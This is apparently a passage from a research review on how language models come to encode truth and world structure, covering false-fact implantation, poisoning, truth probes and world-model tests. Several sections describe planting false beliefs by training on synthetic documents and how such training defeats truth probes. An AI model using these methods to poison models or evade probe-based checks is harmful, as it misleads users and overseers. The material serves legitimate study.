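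In Krestnikov's experiments, by contrast, the proportion of consistent errors mattered a great deal. The difference probably arises because an attacker's secret phrase almost never appears in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text does not contradict the 250 documents. A false claim about the capital of France, however, conflicts with much of what people have written about Paris. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents it takes to change a model's answer about a familiar fact.

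In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training a language model on false facts. For each of 24 false claims, they described a world in which the claim was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on the documents mixed with ordinary web text. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether it used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it still gave that temperature when challenged.

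Training implanted most of the false facts successfully. The models applied them in tasks and estimates several steps removed from the original claim, and defended them over four rounds of argument with another model. Letting the models reason for longer hardly helped them find the mistakes. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The effect usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

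Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much less firmly implanted. After training on documents about a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. With stricter probes, the researchers could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The exceptions were the most plausible falsehoods, including all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended. The probability the original model assigned to a false claim was a good predictor of how well training would implant it.

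Training was more effective when the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly. Realistic style mattered little. Labels warning that the documents were false weakened the effect only for the most implausible claims. Varying the documents made almost no difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the false fact in related problems, much as varied biographies helped models use true facts.

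Lack of variety in the training statements may explain why some planted falsehoods have only shallow effects. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements built from templates, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each altered fact. In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used a fixed procedure to infer a choice of capital from the answers. The false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements. Other wrong choices also became more common. One model's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%, more than its choices of the false capital could explain.

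Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The models often did not reproduce the inflated number but still repeated the story. Models trained on posts with the correct figure of 24 also made the false claim if the posts used the misleading wording about arrests.

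Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training Qwen3-8B on false documents to implant a single false fact also made it worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

### How far the small experiments carry over

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than the ones in the study and train on far more varied text. Even on Wikipedia text, the results only partly held up. When Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so the result for consistent errors held. But random replacements had too many possible forms. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 wrong alternatives, and a model trained on unaltered text gave the right name only 5.6% of the combined probability. The study therefore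 shows the modest preference for truth over random errors only in mathematics.

The result for consistent errors probably carries over to ordinary text, except that a falsehood there is hardest for a model to reject when it is consistent with the rest of the training text as well as with itself. Krestnikov's false rules competed with the corresponding true rules and little else, so being consistent with themselves was enough. In ordinary text, a false claim about gravity also conflicts with claims about orbits, tides and the length of the year. This would explain why the inverse cube law was easier to dislodge than an invented recent event.

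Slocum and colleagues' method also gives falsehoods an advantage that most do not have on the web. They trained their models on tens of thousands of documents about one claim after the rest of training, without a matching set defending the truth. In web training data, a hoax is usually mixed with corrections and unrelated text from the start of training.

Krestnikov added connections of this kind to the mathematical text, with checks that linked the wrong solutions to other types of problem. The correct solution then won 71% of pairwise comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47%. In models with 86 million parameters, it won 61%. But Krestnikov did not calculate its share against all possible wrong solutions in this experiment, so the improvement could be another artifact of the pairwise test.

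## How a model learns to tell reliable text from unreliable text

A web page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can predict the second one better, so training on next-token prediction can teach a model to track how reliable a text is, even though no one labels the text as true or false.

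Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They showed that in small networks this pattern is enough to produce an internal signal that separates true from false statements.

### What the signal saves

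The artificial data consists of sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In words, a sequence might read "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes are correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences. In the rest, both are random picks from a long list, so they are nearly always wrong.

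Consider a model that has memorised the correct attributes and must predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the rest over the other attributes. If it checks the first pair, it can tell which kind of sequence it has. It can then give the correct attribute nearly all the probability in a truthful sequence, for a loss of about zero, and spread the probability evenly over all n attributes in a random one, for a loss of log n. When n is large, the average losses are

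ignoring the first pair: −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/n]

checking the first pair: (1 − ρ) log n.

The difference between them is

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no question is when the answer is "yes" with probability ρ. With logarithms to base 2, it comes out in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

| Share of truthful sequences | Reduction in loss on the last token (bits) |
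|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

Checking helps most when half the sequences are truthful. When nearly all of them are, there is little to gain from it.

### How a small network detects a mismatch

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer. It represents each token as a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. To predict the last token, the network averages information from the three tokens before it.

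After training, the subject "capital of France" adds a vector component for Paris, the attribute the network has learned to associate with it. The attribute in the text subtracts its own component. If that attribute is Paris, the two components largely cancel. If it is Rome, a positive component for Paris and a negative one for Rome both remain, so the vector is longer.

The network then normalises the vector by dividing it by its length. If the length is 1.41 after a true pair and 2 after a false pair, a component that equals 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 after the true pair and 0.5 after the false one, and a probe can use this difference to tell the pairs apart. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no probe based on a weighted sum could tell the pairs apart at the first attribute.

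The mismatch also makes the network less confident in its prediction. After a true pair, "British", the expected attribute of the second subject, stands out. After a false pair, "Paris" does not cancel, so it ties with "British", and the extra length shrinks both.

When the researchers trained every part of a one-layer network on data in which 99% of sequences were truthful, it learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct attribute a probability of about 1 even in false sequences. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the network became less confident on false sequences at about the same time. This order makes sense, because a network cannot detect a wrong attribute until it has learned the right one. The signal took longer to appear when more of the sequences were truthful, and it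 appeared at 99.9% but not at 100%. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

### Evidence from news articles and larger models

To check whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. Among mentions with a definite label, 2.1% were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if such mentions were scattered at random. This is weaker evidence that falsehoods cluster than it seems, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that workers called off a strike contains a certain-false event but no false statement.

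Tests on a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, support the hypothesis more directly. The model completed sentences about which languages people speak, and it gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. The researchers then computed the average difference between the model's representations of true and false statements and added a multiple of it to the representations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, which suggests that the signal affects the model's output.

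Pythia-6.9B, an open model with copies saved throughout training, only partly matched the small networks. Between step 1,000 and the end of training, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 0.6% to 87.5%, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.47 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. But the truth signal strengthened while the model was still memorising facts, and it built up gradually over many layers. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation created it. Large models may therefore form a truth signal in some other way.

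In the artificial data, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. If most of the text repeated the same wrong answer, as with a consistent false rule, the same mechanism would treat that answer as true and the correct answer as false.

### Personas

Real text, unlike the four-token sequences, contains many clues about who wrote it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues had earlier proposed, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), that models use such clues. In their account, a model groups sources that tend to be right and write in similar ways, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*. They call what these sources share a truthful persona. When a text seems to come from this group, the model continues it as a member of the group would, even on a new topic.

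Researchers tested the idea by training small transformers on equations, each labelled with an invented author. Every operator had a right and a wrong meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 or wrongly give 1. In one version of the data, some authors were usually right about every operator and others were usually wrong. In the other version, each author was right about a different selection of operators. The researchers then tested the models on an operator they had never seen certain authors use.

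In the first version, the model predicted the right answer for authors who had been right elsewhere and the wrong answer for those who had been wrong. In the second, it showed no clear pattern and predicted wrong answers even for the most truthful of the test authors. Models can thus extend an author's reliability to a new topic if sources that are right about one thing tend to be right about others. Probes could recover both the right and the wrong answer from the network's representations, whichever author the equation named, which suggests that the network computes both answers and then selects one.

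The evidence from a real chatbot is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a chatbot from 2023, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions. It then answered 74% of the other questions truthfully, up from 39%, although the training answers contained no facts that would help. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10%. But right answers in TruthfulQA are often denials, so the model may only have learned to deny claims more often. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

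### Learning which sources to rely on

A model might also learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during training. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this by giving famous people random aliases. The training text contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that represents a source and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. It also contained separate questions and answers about xyz. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while definitions with another tag always named the wrong person.

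In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, all correct and without any questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those that had come with the reliable tag, although only the tags distinguished the two sources. The effect was small but statistically significant, and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. It disappeared when the person's name came before the alias, which is consistent with the reversal curse.

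When the tags were only mostly dependable, the model relied more on false definitions from the usually reliable source than on true definitions from the usually unreliable one. In one test, the model also did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

Writing style can play the same role as a tag. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two contradictory sets of biographies, written in different styles. The model favoured facts in newspaper style over those in the style of a novel 64% of the time, and over those in social media style 61% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over badly spelled text 60% of the time. It showed no preference between newspaper and scientific style. Asking the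 test questions in the style of a novel made little difference.

To find the cause, they then attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added further biographies in a neutral style, most of which agreed with the first group. The model then also favoured the first group's facts about people who had no extra biographies. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, it favoured neither. The same method removed the preference for newspaper style over novels, and reversed it when nine out of ten extra biographies agreed with the novels. A model may therefore favour formal writing because formal texts usually agree with the rest of its training data. If formal sources shared a mistake that informal ones corrected, this preference would lead the model to favour the mistake.

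### Labelling documents with their source

These experiments used artificial facts and models that had already finished their main training. Other researchers have added source information to the main training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, trained with each document's web address placed before it. They learned faster, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer their answers. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping the addresses in news text gives a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose answer depends on the place. Publication dates could similarly help with questions such as who the president is.

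Labels can also hurt performance. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt, but better on tasks with longer prompts. None of these benefits shows that labels make a model more truthful.

A model that can identify an unreliable source may still follow it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that models have difficulty discounting untrustworthy sources in a prompt, and suggests that training with source labels might help. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy was stated. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, and one that is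 right 0% of the time rules out the answer it gives. Both models still shifted towards the hint in each case.

### What truth probes detect

If a large model has a general signal for truth, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), using Llama 3.3 70B and statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But they were little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

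A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so there is a general signal that a probe trained on narrow data can miss. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise warns that a probe may fail because of how researchers fitted it, so its failure alone does not show that the model lost the information.

The general signal may have little influence on the model's output. Ying and colleagues found that shifting the model's representations along directions specific to one kind of truth raised its confidence in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction lowered it slightly. This is consistent with the Llama 3 8B intervention, which used a direction derived from statements about a single topic.

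Negated sentences are a harder test because a detector that only checks whether the subject and attribute match, like the one in the one-layer network, would get them backwards. It would classify "Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris and Australia do not match. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this behaviour in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on similar sentences but classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds of sentence well. This may explain some of the disagreement in earlier work about whether truth probes work on negated sentences, since researchers often examined a single layer.

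Probes transferred well to some tasks but poorly to others. In layer 25, a probe trained on simple equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model represented whether they were true, but in a different direction. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial rewording weakens the signal too. How well the training text covers a topic does not seem to explain which topics hold up better.

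Most of these tests cannot distinguish truth from consensus, because they use facts that most of the training text gets right. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by testing beliefs from past eras. The direction separating what people of an era believed from what they considered false was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. Truth probes therefore do not simply respond to whatever some group once believed, but they could still be tracking what most people write today.

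Experiments that change what a model reads support the consensus interpretation. In Slocum and colleagues' study, a persuasive prompt often caused truth probes to classify false claims as true, as training on false documents did. Yet models often dropped claims from a prompt when challenged, so the probes were not measuring a settled belief. The study's stricter probes responded partly to how normal a text seemed.

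Sutradhar and Roger used a different method and found that a model did register false statements in its prompt as false. False statements had an average falsity score of 0.534, and true ones 0.007. After the model was trained on synthetic documents to make it believe statements in a marked part of the prompt, false statements there averaged 0.013 and true ones 0.010. The difference remained negligible when they refitted the method to the trained model, which suggests that the training had removed the signal itself.

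## Learning a map from routes: which records reveal a world's structure

The facts in the experiments so far were mostly independent, so a model could learn where Dante came from without learning anything about Paris. The streets of a city are connected, and a model that has learned the connections can work out routes that nobody recorded. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn the street map of Manhattan. Their version of the map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. They trained models on different kinds of routes through this map, so comparing the models shows how the choice of records affects the world model.

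Each training example contained numbers identifying the starting intersection and the destination, and a list of compass directions such as "N, NE, E". The models were transformers trained to predict the next token, without a map or coordinates.

The researchers made three sets of routes. For the shortest-path data, they took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and computed the shortest route between each pair. For the noisy data, they added random delays to the streets, as traffic would, and recomputed the routes with 50 different sets of delays. For the random walks, they started at a random intersection and chose a random street at every step, for up to 100 turns, and the place where the walk ended counted as its destination.

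All three models seemed to have learned the city's map. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

### Why legal moves prove little

A model can nearly always choose a legal next move even if it has learned nothing about its world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full. Players drop discs into seven columns, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, regardless of earlier moves, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

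The model's failure to track the board shows only over longer sequences. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which contains 10 discs on one and 20 on the other. Any single move is legal on both. But the first board has room for 981 more discs in that column and the second does not, so a test has to follow the game that far to tell them apart.

In a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, implies that any two different states differ in at least one possible continuation. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on the theorem. The tests require a world of this kind, so they suit street maps and board games but not, for example, planetary orbits.

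### Comparing what can follow two routes

Suppose one taxi goes north and then east around a block, while another goes east and then north. They end up at the same corner. If they are heading for the same destination, every continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other, so a model that has learned the map should treat them alike. The compression test checks whether it does. The distinction test checks whether the model allows different continuations after routes that lead to different places.

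More formally, let s be the beginning of a route and q(s) the state it leads to, which here means the current intersection together with the destination. Let W(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and M(s) the set that the model accepts after s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A model has fully recovered the map if

M(s) = W(q(s)) for every legal s.

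The compression test takes two routes s₁ and s₂ with q(s₁) = q(s₂) and checks that every continuation in M(s₁) is also in M(s₂). There are too many continuations to check them all, so the researchers had the model generate 30 continuations of one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. Compression precision is the average pass rate.

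For the distinction test, q(s₁) and q(s₂) differ. Let D be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q(s₁) but not from q(s₂). Then

distinction recall = |D ∩ (M(s₁) ∖ M(s₂))| / |D|,

which is the share of the real differences that the model recognises. (The symbol ∖ means "in the first set but not in the second".) Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that match real differences on the map.

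The Connect 4 model accepts the same moves after every sequence, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has a distinction recall of zero. A model therefore needs to pass both tests.

### Results for the three kinds of route

Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the taxi could still reach its destination.

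| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
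| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A typical shortest-path route has about 38 turns, so when 1% of turns are detours, roughly a third of trips include at least one. The shortest-path model failed on about a third of its trips, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

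The test scores depend on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to one in a million raises the random-walk model's compression precision to 0.99 but reduces its distinction recall to 0.11. No model did well on both tests at any threshold the researchers tried.

The three models also differed in size and in how much data they had, but the noisy-path model helps to separate these factors. It was as large as the random-walk model and processed more text, about 8 billion tokens against 5 billion, because it went through its data five times. Yet it scored about as badly as the small shortest-path model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later included a random-walk model about as small as the shortest-path one, with a compression precision of 0.52. Model size therefore does not explain the gap. The number of different routes might explain some of it, since there were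 three times as many random walks as noisy paths. But the noisy data had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path data and produced no better map.

### Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) had already reported signs of a world model in a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, so the model had not simply memorised games.

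Probes could read the board from the model's representations. At best, they misjudged the contents of a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for probes applied to an untrained network. These probes were small neural networks, and simpler ones based on weighted sums did badly. But *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Neel Nanda and colleagues got the error of such simpler probes below 10% in 2023. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. Li and colleagues also altered the representations so that the probe's output showed a different board, and found evidence that the model's predicted moves changed to match.

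A second model, trained on championship games, did worse. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe error was 9.4%. Vafa and colleagues' tests showed a much larger difference between the two models. The random-game model scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the random-game model still completed 97% of games legally, but the championship model completed only 5%.

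The amount of data again differed, this time by a factor of nearly 180. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on equal numbers of games. With 20,000 games, all seven made fewer illegal moves after training on championship games than on random ones. GPT-2's error rate, for example, was 17.7% with championship games and 26.8% with random ones. However, Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of games it had trained on, and championship games are probably easier to predict because experts repeat the same openings. Their experiment does not show how models trained on equal numbers of games would perform in unusual positions.

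### What expert records leave out

On a shortest path, the position and the destination almost always determine the next turn. Legal turns that lead away from the destination almost never appear in the data, and neither do turns into walls. Since next-token prediction rewards matching these frequencies, a model does best by giving both kinds of turn a probability near zero, and it gets no information about which kind is possible. Similarly, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that chess games between good players do not let a model distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

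In a random walk, every street that leaves an intersection is about equally likely until the walk nears its end, and impossible turns never occur. A model therefore reduces its loss mainly by learning which streets leave each intersection and keeping track of where the taxi is. At an intersection with two exits, doing this gives a loss of 0.69 nats, compared with 2.08 for guessing among the eight compass directions.

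The shortest-path data contains an average of more than 11,000 trips along each street, but little variety in what drivers do at intersections. Its drivers also never have to recover from a wrong turn.

A perfect imitator of shortest paths would score badly on distinction recall even if it had a complete internal map, because it would give slow but legal turns a probability below 1%. The detour test avoids this problem, since the model only has to choose legal turns that reach the destination, but it also puts the model in situations its training never covered.

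Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map inside the models instead. From the random-walk model's representations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 12.7% for the shortest-path model and 17.1% for the noisy-path one. Probes for the streets between intersections showed a similar gap. Yet all three models represented the direction of the destination, and the researchers could steer each model by changing that representation. The shortest-path model had apparently learned which way to head without learning most of the map. Vafa and colleagues' probe had identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-path model, but that figure averages over typical trips, so busy intersections count for more.

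### Chess as a counterexample

Random records do not always produce the better model. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models of equal size on random games and on games between skilled players, then measured how often the models made illegal moves against opponents that made only legal ones. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of games, compared with 82% for the model trained on 500,000 high-quality human games. With more training data, the rates were 67% after 10 million random games and 11% after 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

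This overstates how sound the Lichess model was, because each test began with an opening from its training data. Starting from positions reached by 60 random moves raised its failure rate from 11% to 50%. Against the strongest opponent, which chose the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply, the rate rose from about 39% to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good games plays good moves, which lead to positions like those in its training data and so hide gaps in its knowledge of the rules.

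But even 86% is below the 97% the same opponent achieved against the largest random-game model. One likely reason is that chess has far more positions than Manhattan has intersections, so 10 million random games leave most kinds of position uncovered. The random-game models were still improving as their data grew. They also must spread probability over all the legal moves, often several dozen, so a small error can make an illegal move the top prediction.

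### Changing the training objective

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) later tried to get better maps from the same taxi routes by changing what the model has to predict. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, they applied multi-token prediction to the shortest-path data, training the model to predict several tokens ahead as well as the next one. Compression precision was 0.108 with ordinary training, 0.114 when the model predicted eight tokens, and 0.143 when training also pushed the model's predictions towards its own later representations. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%.

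Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. The compression score was 0.65 with ordinary training, 0.64 with multi-token prediction, and 0.71 when the model was trained to predict its own next representation. When 75% of turns were detours, 85% of the routes were valid after ordinary training and 95% with either of the other methods. These scores are not directly comparable with Vafa and colleagues', because Teoh and colleagues tested shorter trips. Still, changing the training objective on the shortest-path data made much less difference than replacing that data with random walks.

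### A good map, unreliably used

In Vafa and colleagues' experiment, even the random-walk model failed the compression test for half of the states. The map they drew from its routes included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

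Beckmann and colleagues examined the same model and reached a different conclusion. They edited its representation of the current intersection so that it matched a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. If the model uses its internal map, it should now choose the turn that leads to the destination from the new position. For 94% of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials.

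They argue that the model makes errors because it loses track of its location on the map. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. Many of these mix-ups don't lead to illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations.

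This also explains many of the compression failures. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes from that test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, they could read the correct intersection from the representations after both routes. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Balogh and Jelasity found a similar gap in chess. In one test, about 86% of the illegal moves made by their largest random-game model were also illegal on the board that a probe read from the model's representations.

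The random-walk model's score of 0.50 therefore understates how much of the map it had learned. Its remaining errors depend partly on the data. The signal for the current intersection was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test in which the model produced its illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues expect that training on more such situations would help.

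## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted where a planet would be but did not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. A neural network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's geometry, something like Newton's law, or neither.

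The taxi-route tests do not work for orbits, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) developed one that does. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stopped moving.

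### The inductive bias probe

In Newton's account, a planet's next position depends on the system's state: its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe tests whether a model relies on that state when it learns something new. A learner given only a few examples has to extrapolate, and how it extrapolates reveals which inputs it treats as similar.

The researchers make a small dataset in which each answer depends only on the state. They fine-tune the model on it, which means training it a little further, and record its answers for new inputs. They repeat this with many other datasets. If the model extrapolates from the state, two inputs with the same state should get the same answer as each other, whichever dataset was used.

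The procedure is simplest when the states are finite in number, as in Othello. The researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples. They computed two scores over many such datasets:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose top choice was a legal Othello move 99.9% of the time scored only 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second. It was especially likely to confuse pairs of different boards that allowed the same legal moves. The second score was 0.46 for those pairs, compared with 0.63 for other pairs. Learning to predict moves still helped the model with another task. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time,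 compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch.

The test of the orbit model used 100 datasets in which the answer was a weighted sum of the quantities that make up the state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

### The force laws

Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model on the true forces at 1% of the recorded points in our solar system, after scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. This scaling removed the masses, so the model needed only the planet's distance and direction from the Sun to predict the force. Its predictions for the other points were still poor.

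They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
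| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not include the distance. A search of this kind returns some formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so these formulas are not evidence of laws that the network had learned. They do show that its predictions did not follow Newton's law. As a check, the researchers made predictions by looking up the two most similar known states, and the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

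That comparison favours the lookup method, which received the masses directly. The transformer had to infer them from the orbits, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses. The formula derived from that model's predictions, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

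Knowing Newton's law from text may not be enough either. In a small test, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without telling them the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the learner. They changed three things.

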